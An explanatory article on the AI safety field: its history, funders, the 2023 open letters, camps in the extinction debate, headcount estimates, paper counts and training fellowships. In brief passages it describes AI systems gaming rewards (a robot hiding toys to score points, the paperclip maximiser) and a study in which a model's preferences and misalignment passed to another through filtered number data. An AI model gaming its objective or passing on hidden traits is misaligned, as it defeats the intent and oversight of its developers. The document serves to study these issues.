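# The AI safety research community and the debate over AI's future: people, money and positions

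## What AI safety is and how the field began

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, mainly the advanced general-purpose ones that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build. Around 2000 it concerned a few philosophers and programmers, whom most computer scientists ignored. Today it is a field with its own funders and institutes, and many of its researchers work for the companies building the systems they worry about. These researchers disagree about much, including whether anyone should build such systems at all, and they argue in public with critics who consider their worries exaggerated or misdirected.

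A hypothetical cleaning robot illustrates the basic difficulty. It earns a point each time its camera records a tidy floor, and its owner wants the toys put in the toy box. The robot can earn the same points by pushing the toys under the sofa, or by keeping its camera on the one corner where nobody plays. In either case, the robot has followed its instructions without malfunctioning, but it hasn't tidied the house.

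Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to close this gap, so that AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Technical AI safety is the broader term for scientific and engineering research on the systems themselves. It includes alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation (testing what a model can and will do). AI governance is work on the laws, policies, standards and institutions that direct how people build and use AI. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able rather than safer, but it overlaps with safety research. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product.

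A capabilities researcher has to show that a system can do something, while an alignment researcher has to show that a system won't do something, even when a user tries to provoke it and even if it behaves better in tests than in use. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that a 99.9% success rate is excellent in most of AI, but in alignment the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophic failure. He takes aviation as his model, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. He concedes that this figure doesn't carry over to AI, which has no long accident record from which to calculate a comparable one.

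The catastrophic risk most often considered is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an irreversible loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term roughly this way in 2002. A permanent worldwide tyranny would meet the second half of the definition even if everyone survived it.

Not everyone accepts that AI safety should be mainly about such things. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the simplest account, on which any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field. They find that this account fits poorly with how people in the field talk. It counts repairing a hiring program that marks down women as AI safety, but someone who does that work will more likely call it AI ethics, and may resent a use of "safety" that leaves discrimination out.

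### From 2000 to ChatGPT

The worry behind AI safety predates the field. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly efficient machines bring nearer "the catastrophe" of their own dominance.

The first organisation devoted to AI safety was founded to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, started the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Within about three years he had decided that aligning such an AI with human values would be a separate problem, and the institute moved most of its research to it. The institute remained tiny for years, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On its website, MIRI describes this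 change of aim and says the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop AI development altogether until someone solves alignment.

In November 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, which studied many kinds of existential risk until the university closed it in April 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached far more people than either institute had. In its best-known thought experiment, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns every resource it can reach into paperclips and kills people along the way. The hosts of the philosophy podcast Overthink, in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, stress that this machine is indifferent to people, not malicious. It is like the cleaning robot described earlier, but with much more power. The hosts also credit the book with a large influence on Elon Musk.

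The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others started the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, in 2014. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it brought about 80 AI researchers, executives and scholars to Puerto Rico. Conn (2015), reviewing the year for the institute, recalled that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the meeting, and that essentially everyone there had signed an open letter supporting safety research by the end. This is the organiser's own account, but the grants that followed are a matter of record. Musk announced a donation of $10 million. Nearly 300 teams applied for the first round of grants, and 37 of them shared about $7 million.

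Part of that sum came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became one of the field's main funders. Musk's contribution to the round was capped at $6 million, so the foundation added $1,186,000 to keep good proposals from going unfunded. It described the round as the field's first formal call for proposals. One of the advisers who read the applications was Dario Amodei, later chief executive of Anthropic. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has been the method behind every frontier model since then, but the foundation's staff acknowledged that it was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners, perhaps in part because strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn over the small budgets.

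OpenAI followed in December 2015, as a non-profit with Musk and Sam Altman among its founders and a declared aim of building AI that benefits humanity. The next June, Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats that paper as the point where the philosophers' concerns became a technical agenda. It set out five problems:

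- Negative side effects: the robot breaks a vase on its way to the toys.
- Reward hacking: the robot pushes the toys under the sofa.
- Scalable oversight: people have to supervise a system whose work they can't afford to check in full.
- Safe exploration: a system that learns by trial and error has to avoid disastrous trials.
- Distributional shift: a system meets conditions unlike those of its training.

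None of the five presupposes a superintelligence, and a graduate student could start on any of them with the equipment of the day.

In 2021 Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which Fortune (2023) still described as a startup of breakaway researchers. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Shazeda Ahmed, a UCLA researcher who studies the AI safety community, told Overthink that many sceptics on the community's fringes suddenly became very concerned once they saw what ChatGPT could do. She herself is unimpressed by it and calls its public release a marketing stunt.

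### Effective altruists and rationalists

Two overlapping communities supplied much of the field's early staff, money and vocabulary. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, grew up around Oxford philosophers from about 2009. One of its early ideas was "earning to give", which meant taking the best-paid job you could get and donating a tenth of the income, later more. Many of its members came to AI through longtermism, the view that the welfare of people living centuries from now should weigh heavily in what we do today. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average if only the eight billion people now alive count, and a million more if a trillion future people count as well. People who accept the second calculation and believe that AI could cause extinction will consider few other charities as effective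 as those working to reduce that risk.

The rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better. AI was a constant topic, and researchers still post work there before, or instead of, sending it to a journal.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) wrote the fullest outside study of the AI safety community, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that its overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a set of people with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, which sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They open with the example of a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends the evenings reading forum papers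 on how to make them safer. Each step leads to the next, and the student never leaves the community.

Ahmed said on Overthink that the recruits came mostly from computer science, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy, and that they read the same few books. The community was not very big when her team began work in 2022, she said, but it was very well funded. Some of that money came from the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried set up that year to back longtermist causes, including AI safety. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt in November.

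Ahmed, a critic, thinks much of the talk about extinction is speculation, but her description of how the field works doesn't depend on that judgement. People who take the risk seriously have said similar things. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, argues that researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem of their own outside the universities, and so shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. A closed circle of readers and funders is a good reason to want outside checks on its conclusions, but it doesn't show that those conclusions are false.

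The tie to effective altruism has since loosened. A post on the movement's own forum, *The soul of EA is in trouble*, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now call themselves just people working on AI safety. Recruitment under the old name continues, however. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) opens at the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, which included talk of careers.

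### The two letters of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated eight days later, asked all AI labs to "immediately pause" training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, the labs were to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. For the longer term, the signatories asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research. They did not ask for a halt to AI development in general, and the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that systems already on the market could stay in use.

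The signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning. More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Fortune covered the letter on 29 March, and more than 31,000 eventually did. The drafters had tried to reach beyond the AI safety community. Their first footnote lists Bostrom's book together with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critique of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. But within days Bender, Gebru and their co-authors publicly rejected the letter. No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. That July, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

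The second text was a single sentence. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that leading scientists and executives wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did. Bengio signed again, this time with Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, and the heads of the three companies that the pause letter had been aimed at: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic.

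The statement was deliberately brief. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote a preamble more than twice as long, explaining that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Another announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, expressed the hope of moving the subject into the "overton window", the range of opinions a person can hold in public without seeming absurd. The statement contains no probability, date or policy, so a chief executive could sign it and continue training models.

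The bid for respectability probably succeeded. Extinction became a regular topic in the news, and in November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety. But ChatGPT had already changed the mood, and nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of the two letters. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for much more, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

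### Four positions

Two questions sort most of the people in the public argument: how dangerous is advanced AI, and should anyone slow it down?

| Position | How dangerous is advanced AI? | Should it be slowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | Less dangerous than doing without it | No. Build faster, with few legal restraints |
| Pessimists | Extinction is likely if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods | Yes. Halt, by international agreement |
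| People who would build with safeguards | Catastrophe is possible but avoidable | Sometimes, if tests or events show the need |
| People who think the extinction debate is mistaken | Extinction is remote or speculative; many point to harms already here | Divided. Some want strict rules on today's products, others see no case for delay |

An answer to the first question doesn't settle the second. Someone can think catastrophe is likely and still oppose a pause because they think a less careful rival would carry on. The last row is the most varied of the four. It includes Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, who opposes fast development. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, blamed the movement itself for "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems".

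The labels people use for each other are less useful than the table. "Doomer" predates this debate and was used in the 2000s for people who expected civilisation to collapse when the oil ran out. It is unclear who first applied it to AI pessimists. Opponents use it as an insult, and some pessimists have adopted it. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", came from effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, and almost nobody applies it to themselves.

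The labels "doomer" and "decel" both blur important distinctions. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* refers to the "doomer" canon that inspired Altman to found OpenAI, the company that released ChatGPT. If "doomer" can describe the ideas behind that company, it gives little indication of what a person wants to happen next. "Decel" is also too broad, since it covers both Yudkowsky, who wants development to stop, and an engineer at an AI company who wants a few more weeks of testing before a release.

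## How many people work on AI safety

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers. The best-known recent estimate is about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worldwide, with two half-time researchers counted as one. It comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the LessWrong forum. McAleese had estimated 300 FTEs in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work (governance, policy and advocacy) in 2022. By September 2025, his estimates had risen to about 600 and 500.

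People in the field care how many people work on AI safety because one extra person probably makes more difference when fewer people already work on a problem. A low count is therefore part of the argument for choosing a career in AI safety.

### How McAleese counted

McAleese listed every AI safety organisation he could find, with the year it opened. He estimated the number of full-time equivalents at each from its team page, LinkedIn, its publications and who had worked on them, and he calls each estimate "an intuitive guess". The technical list has 70 organisations and 629 full-time equivalents, or 604 excluding three groups that have closed. Its largest entries are the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40) and METR (31), a non-profit that tests frontier models. About a dozen entries are one professor's research group, and a few are a single person.

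He then calculated totals for each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted curves to them. For technical work, an exponential curve fitted best, with organisations growing 24% a year and FTEs 21%. For non-technical work, he used a straight line and reported growth of about 30% a year. That figure can only be a rough average, because a straight line adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth falls over time.

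Some figures in the post's text and tables don't match. McAleese gives 629 technical FTEs in the text but 645 in the table's total line, although the table's rows add up to 629. The 645 may be left over from an earlier version, since McAleese removed a duplicate entry for Apart Research after a reader noticed it. For non-technical work, he gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs in the text but 45 and 489 in the table. The FTE totals differ by only 2 or 3%, which hardly matters when the entry for a single large company could be wrong by half.

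### How fast the field grew

An increase from 400 to 1,100 in three years is growth of 40% a year. McAleese's fitted rates are much lower, at 21% a year for technical work and 30% for non-technical work. At those rates, 300 technical FTEs and 100 non-technical FTEs would have grown to about 530 and 220 by 2025. That total of about 750 is 350 short of his estimate.

Part of the gap arises because McAleese's 2025 count included organisations that already existed in 2022 but that he hadn't counted then. The rest comes from how he estimated staff numbers for earlier years. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its present size. In 2025 he gave each organisation its present staff in every year since it opened, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year of its founding. This inflates the early figures and makes growth look slower.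 A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people then worked on existential risk from AI. McAleese's model gave about 50, and he agreed that this was too high.

Using the 2025 list of organisations for both years removes the effect of the list having grown. The organisations on it that already existed in 2022 account for 386 technical and 294 non-technical FTEs, 680 in total.

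| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, as published | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical, as published | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total, as published | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |
| Total, using the 2025 list for both years | 680 | 1,093 | 17% |

The 17% growth rate is too low because it assumes that no organisation open in 2022 has grown since. That would mean Anthropic already had its 40 safety researchers when it was a year old. The 40% rate is too high because it counts as new some people who were already working in the field in 2022 but whom McAleese hadn't found. The real rate is between the two, and 25 to 30% seems a reasonable guess.

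The 71% figure for non-technical work is the least reliable. In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk and explicitly excluded problems such as bias, but his 2025 list includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work largely on the present-day effects of AI.

Still, the field clearly grew. Organisations listed as founded in 2023 or later account for 438 of the FTEs on the 2025 lists, about 40% of the total. A few of these aren't really new. For example, MIRI appears as a technical institute that closed in 2024 and again as an advocacy group that opened the same year. But most are new, including the British institute and the European AI Office. McAleese also found over 300 researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022. Adding a label to a profile is easy, so some of that rise may only reflect the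 label's popularity.

### Who belongs in the count

Harding and Kirk-Giannini found it hard to say which research counts as AI safety. McAleese had to decide this for each organisation, and he could easily have decided several cases differently.

Commenters were surprised that the count for frontier companies gave Anthropic only 40 full-time equivalents (FTEs) and Google DeepMind 30. One thought that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, judging partly from their published research. He accepted that he might have missed many people who work on safety part of the time. He listed all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability, although the company also does other kinds of safety research. His non-technical count lists 10 FTEs each for OpenAI and DeepMind and has no entry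 for Anthropic.

Counts based on lists of AI safety organisations usually miss some academics, which makes the total too low. Someone who spends a third of the week on making models robust and the rest on ordinary machine learning should count as a third of a full-time equivalent (FTE), but is usually left out. So is a professor who works on safety full-time but calls it something else.

McAleese's figures for the policy institutes, by contrast, are probably too high. He gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge 25 FTEs. One of its researchers told him that perhaps a quarter of them work on the governance of the most advanced AI, and he conceded that the entry might be too high. He gave the European AI Office 50, as many as any organisation on either list. Its officials apply the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, which involves copyright and transparency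 as well as catastrophic risk. McAleese tried to enter only the relevant fraction of each non-technical organisation's staff, but he had to guess both the fraction and the number of staff.

One commenter argued that the true total is 50 to 100% higher than McAleese's estimate. Whenever McAleese updates his data, his figures for past years rise, apparently because he keeps finding people who had already been in the field for years. If he is missing as many people today as he was before, the true number for 2025 was between 1,650 and 2,200. McAleese replied, correctly, that his new method of estimating past numbers also raises the old figures. His estimate for 2016 went from under 50 technical researchers to over 100, partly because the model assumes that organisations that were young then already had their present staff. The revisions therefore make an undercount likely but don't establish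 its size.

The field is much smaller under a narrow definition. Chi Nguyen's LessWrong post "PSA: Almost nobody is working on alignment" concerns core alignment research. A June 2026 summary of the post on PulseAugur, a site of machine-written news summaries, names only a few places that do this research, including the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research institute. McAleese counts four FTEs at that institute and 12 across all the active groups he classes as theory or "agent foundations" (the mathematics of goal-directed systems).

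### Safety staff at the leading companies

Parmy Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in her March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. They made up about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had around 200 of them, and xAI reportedly had two or three.

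McAleese counted only 105 people in total at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including governance staff. Most of the difference is at OpenAI, where he counted 25.

Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI helps explain the difference. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, also put the number at about 200, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). He listed a team that builds guardrails and runs evaluations, another that handles the company's framework for severe risks, and an alignment team that helps train models to act on human values. He also included a model policy team, which writes the document on how the models should behave, and other teams that carry out investigations. His count therefore includes engineers who build filters against dangerous requests, while McAleese was looking for research teams and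 would probably have left those engineers out.

Olson's 3.4% needs careful interpretation for the same reason. Mentat points out that she didn't define "safety", and that alignment research, policy and policing users are different jobs. The 11,000 also include salespeople, lawyers and accountants, so safety must be a larger share of the technical staff than of the whole workforce.

### Closed teams and departures

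OpenAI has repeatedly closed or merged teams with safety in their remit. Its superalignment team, which had about 20 people, worked on how to control AI much more capable than humans. The company dissolved it in May 2024 after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. The AGI readiness team went that October. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental work.)

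Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned from OpenAI that spring, told Fortune (2024) that colleagues focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized". He estimated that about 30 people there had worked on it and about 16 remained. He said the change began before November 2023. That month the board fired Sam Altman and soon rehired him, and three directors concerned with AGI safety lost their seats. "There was no turning back after that," Kokotajlo said, but he added that he couldn't see what went on behind the scenes.

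OpenAI continued to reorganise in 2026. In February, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had disbanded a seven-person team that Altman had announced in September 2024. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. All seven members moved to other teams, and their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company put safety and research under one new vice-president.

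None of this shows that OpenAI has fewer safety staff than it had in 2023. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the superalignment and AGI readiness research, and his count of 200 people is far higher than Kokotajlo's 30. But Kokotajlo counted people who prepared for systems that didn't exist yet, while many of Kolter's 200 work on the safety of products already on sale. OpenAI could easily have expanded one group while the other shrank, and Kokotajlo's account suggests that it did. The July merger will also make future counts harder, since outsiders can no longer count safety staff by counting the people in the safety department.

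The departure that drew the most attention was that of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, is capabilities work, so the resignation did not change the number of safety researchers. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Coxon's post about leaving got 159 million views. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, thought it had brought existential risk to the centre of public conversation.

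### A range for late 2026

No one seems to have repeated McAleese's count in 2026. The closest substitute is an estimate from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that has sent many people into the field. In January 2023, Benjamin Hilton's *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* raised the organisation's figure from 300 FTEs to 400. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* now puts it at "a few thousand". The article calls McAleese's 1,100 a likely undercount because he included only organisations that describe their work as AI safety.

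80,000 Hours doesn't show how it reached the new figure. But it had no obvious motive to exaggerate, because it argues that AI risk is badly neglected, and a higher headcount weakens that argument.

A more explicit estimate can start from McAleese's 1,100. Fifteen more months of growth would raise that to about 1,300 at 17% a year, or 1,700 at 40%. Replacing his company figures with Olson's adds roughly 270, which puts the low end near 1,600, or a little less without the ethics institutes. If McAleese missed as many people as his critic believes, the total is between about 2,000 and 3,400. A defensible range for late 2026 is therefore 1,500 to 3,500 FTEs, and the true number is most likely near the middle. If the 2025 proportions still hold, a little over half do technical work.

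Whether that number is small depends on the comparison. 80,000 Hours compares it with the staff of a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, which has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and of the World Health Organization, which has more than 8,000. McAleese instead compares it with scientific projects. He estimates that the Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers and that the CERN laboratory has about as many on-site staff, and concludes that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. His figures are rough, since he got them from ChatGPT with web search. One commenter replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. The genome comparison is also too favorable, because that project's scientists knew what a finished sequence would look like, while alignment researchers don't agree on what would count as a solution.

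### Safety staff and capabilities staff

Capabilities researchers are even harder to count. In 2022 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours said there were more than 100,000 of them, compared with about 100 people in technical AI safety. McAleese thought the figure for capabilities researchers was far too high, because he would count only those who improve the abilities of the best systems.

*Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States were designing, training, fine-tuning, scaling or deploying AI systems in March 2026. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise such jobs in advertisements, then estimated the workforce from a database of employee profiles. If 1,500 to 3,500 people work in AI safety, there are between 150 and 350 developers for each of them, even counting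 only developers in the United States. But CSET's definition is broad. It includes engineers who build fraud detectors for banks, for example, and their work does not bring superhuman AI closer.

The ratio is much lower inside the frontier companies. If half of the 11,000 employees in Olson's tally do technical work on models, which is only a guess, there are about 14 capabilities staff for each safety worker. The split is also imprecise because some research serves both purposes.

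It is also unclear whether safety is catching up with capabilities. A commenter on McAleese's post pointed to data suggesting that capabilities staff grow by 30 to 40% a year. At 35%, their number would double in about 2.3 years. Technical safety staff would take 3.6 years at McAleese's estimate of 21%, so the gap would keep widening. But his method understates past growth. His published totals imply that technical safety grew by 26% a year, which is closer to the capabilities rate. These growth rates are too imprecise to settle the matter.

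Hiring plans suggest the gap may widen. Employers advertised 331,445 AI development jobs in the United States in 2025, by CSET's count, about a fifth of all those advertised since 2010. OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a commentary on Olson's column by the anonymous site Intelligibberish. If OpenAI did so and kept 200 safety staff, their share would fall from a little under 5% to 2.5%. To keep the share steady, it would have to hire almost 200 more safety staff.

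## Research papers, training programmes and geography

Research papers are easier to count than people, because conferences publish lists of everything they accept. In 2026 a project part-funded by BlueDot, a training organisation, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of the total) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even though the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS. The total number of accepted papers more than quadrupled over those years, so the share is the better measure of growth.

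### What the paper counts measure

Using only titles and abstracts, the model put each paper into one of four classes (AI safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, or general capabilities) and then gave each safety paper a subject. The most common subjects were interpretability (657 papers); alignment training (457); adversarial robustness, which means resistance to inputs designed to fool a model (298); and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). These four make up almost three-quarters of the 2,328 safety papers. Only nine papers were about control, the study of how to keep an AI system from doing damage even if it is misaligned.

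The count leaves out workshops, preprints, company reports and forum posts, where the field publishes much of its work. It also doesn't measure how relevant a paper is to existential risk, something language models judge badly.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) made a similar count among 69,290 papers from ten venues, including conferences on language processing and AI ethics. One model screened all the papers, and another reread the candidates and dropped those in which safety was only a side issue.

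| Year | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Ten venues (Silva) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | – |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 (8.3%), without NeurIPS | – |

Silva's totals are higher mainly because they cover ten venues instead of three. The shares are close, and both series turn sharply upwards between 2023 and 2024, about when research begun after ChatGPT's release would have reached the conferences. But the two counts are only partly independent, because about 59% of Silva's papers come from the same three conferences, and both projects used DeepSeek models and nearly identical classes.

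The numbers depend heavily on the definition of safety. *Mind the Gap!*, the 2025 study of safety and ethics research, used a broad definition that included robustness and verification. Silva applied the stricter screen to 1,882 papers that the study had labelled as safety, and only 27% of them still counted as safety.

The growth rate also depends on the definition. Silva's confirmed share rose about 13-fold between 2020 and 2025. The share before the second reading was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher every year, so it rose only three- or fourfold. Both shares rose by about six percentage points, which is a safer figure to quote than either multiple.

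### Mainstream subject or wider label?

Most of the growth came from outside the organisations dedicated to AI safety. The three-conference project searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, including the safety-minded AI companies. It found a link in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 from 2026 whose full text it could retrieve. Nine papers are too few for a reliable percentage, but about a third of the papers from all years before 2026 had a link. The project estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, too few to explain the fall.

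One explanation is that AI safety has become an ordinary research subject, which a doctoral student can take up without belonging to the community that Ahmed and colleagues described. The other is that the label now covers work that people would have done anyway. Both are partly true. Silva's rules classify attacks on image classifiers as reliability research and attacks on language models as safety research. Someone who has studied such attacks for ten years could have entered the count by switching to language models, as many machine learning researchers did.

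In 2020 more than half of Silva's safety papers were about understanding models, but by 2025 about 60% were about attacking, testing or constraining them. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers from the six years were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. Conference counts understate the amount of this work, since much of it appears elsewhere. Still, the papers are much better evidence that researchers now study how language models behave than that thousands of them have started to worry about extinction.

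### How people enter the field

Kairos and Constellation, which both run training programmes, describe a common route for researchers. It starts with a BlueDot course and continues through ARENA, an engineering bootcamp, and SPAR, which pairs people with mentors for part-time research. It then leads to MATS, a full-time research fellowship, and finally to a junior job.

BlueDot began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. According to BlueDot's *About us*, its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022, and more than 10,000 people have now taken its free online courses, which also cover biosecurity. BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. If that held for all 10,000, it would be 2,500 people, about as many as work in the whole field, so BlueDot must be counting a smaller group of graduates, defining an impactful role loosely,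 or both.

MATS is much more selective. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and 126 (5.7%) received offers. MATS used language models for much of the early sorting. One screened out applicants who clearly fell short, and others scored the rest against set criteria, which cut the field to 804 before mentors made their choices. MATS says successful applicants to the winter 2027 programme get a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing, and free housing and food. The organisation has supported more than 630 researchers since 2021 and moved to three cohorts a year in 2026.

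Other programmes are smaller or more specialised, and some accept only about 3% of applicants. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* counts a record 74 people in its three-month fellowship on AI governance. ML4Good (2026) announced four more bootcamps in Europe for that summer, for people who have already taken a first step into the field, such as taking a course, attending a local group's events or reading extensively. Companies also train people, as Anthropic does through its fellowship. In one fellowship project, researchers gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the data was filtered, but only between models built on the same base.

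Kairos and Constellation expected between 2,000 and 2,500 people to pass through more than 20 research fellowships in 2026. That is close to the low-to-middle estimates of how many people now work in AI safety. The fellowships will add fewer people than that to the field, because some people do more than one and others already work in the field or won't find a job in it.

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the broadest study of what fellows do after their programmes. Clay examined 647 profiles from nine fellowships and found that about 80% were still working in AI safety. He did not formally define such work, used AI tools to extract some of the data, and included people who were still on a fellowship. He also relied on people who had listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, who are probably more likely than others to have stayed in the field. About 11% later did another fellowship.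 Clay estimated that another 4.5% worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams, so the fellowships also train some people who go into capabilities research.

MATS gives a similar figure of 75% for its alumni from before 2026. Its alumni survey is weaker evidence, since MATS (2026) warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 respondents named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. No one has measured how many of these people would have entered the field without a fellowship.

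### Short of researchers, managers or jobs?

BlueDot thinks the field needs far more people of every kind. Its *Startup studio* put the number working full-time on AI safety at about 2,000 and said it should reach 100,000 by 2030, a 50-fold increase. BlueDot sells nothing, but it exists to supply people to the field.

Kairos and Constellation think generalists (people who manage programmes, recruit staff or run organisations) are scarcer than researchers. They count about seven fellowships for generalists, with roughly 300 places in 2026. They say research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five meet the core requirements. They base this on hiring experience and about 30 conversations with senior staff, and published it while announcing a new programme for generalists.

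One of MATS's leaders argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field's main constraint is a shortage of new organisations and training programmes. Applications from would-be fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year, but the number of researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. At that rate the field would be six times as large after eight years, short of the tenfold to hundredfold growth the essay advocates. The essay argues that funders and advanced programmes can keep their standards high during rapid growth, and that the field could produce more good research in total even if the average quality fell. But it describes itself as "a lot of hot takes", and nobody seems to have good data on how many capable founders the field lacks.

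Applicants see a shortage of jobs. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One organisation received 670 applications for one post. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, and some employers preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk hiring the wrong person. Most of the applicants interviewed came forward after an earlier article on the same problem, so the sample probably over-represents frustrated people. But AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found the same pattern in job advertisements. In June 2026, only about four of 69 vacancies (6%) at eight organisations were clearly open to people early in their careers.

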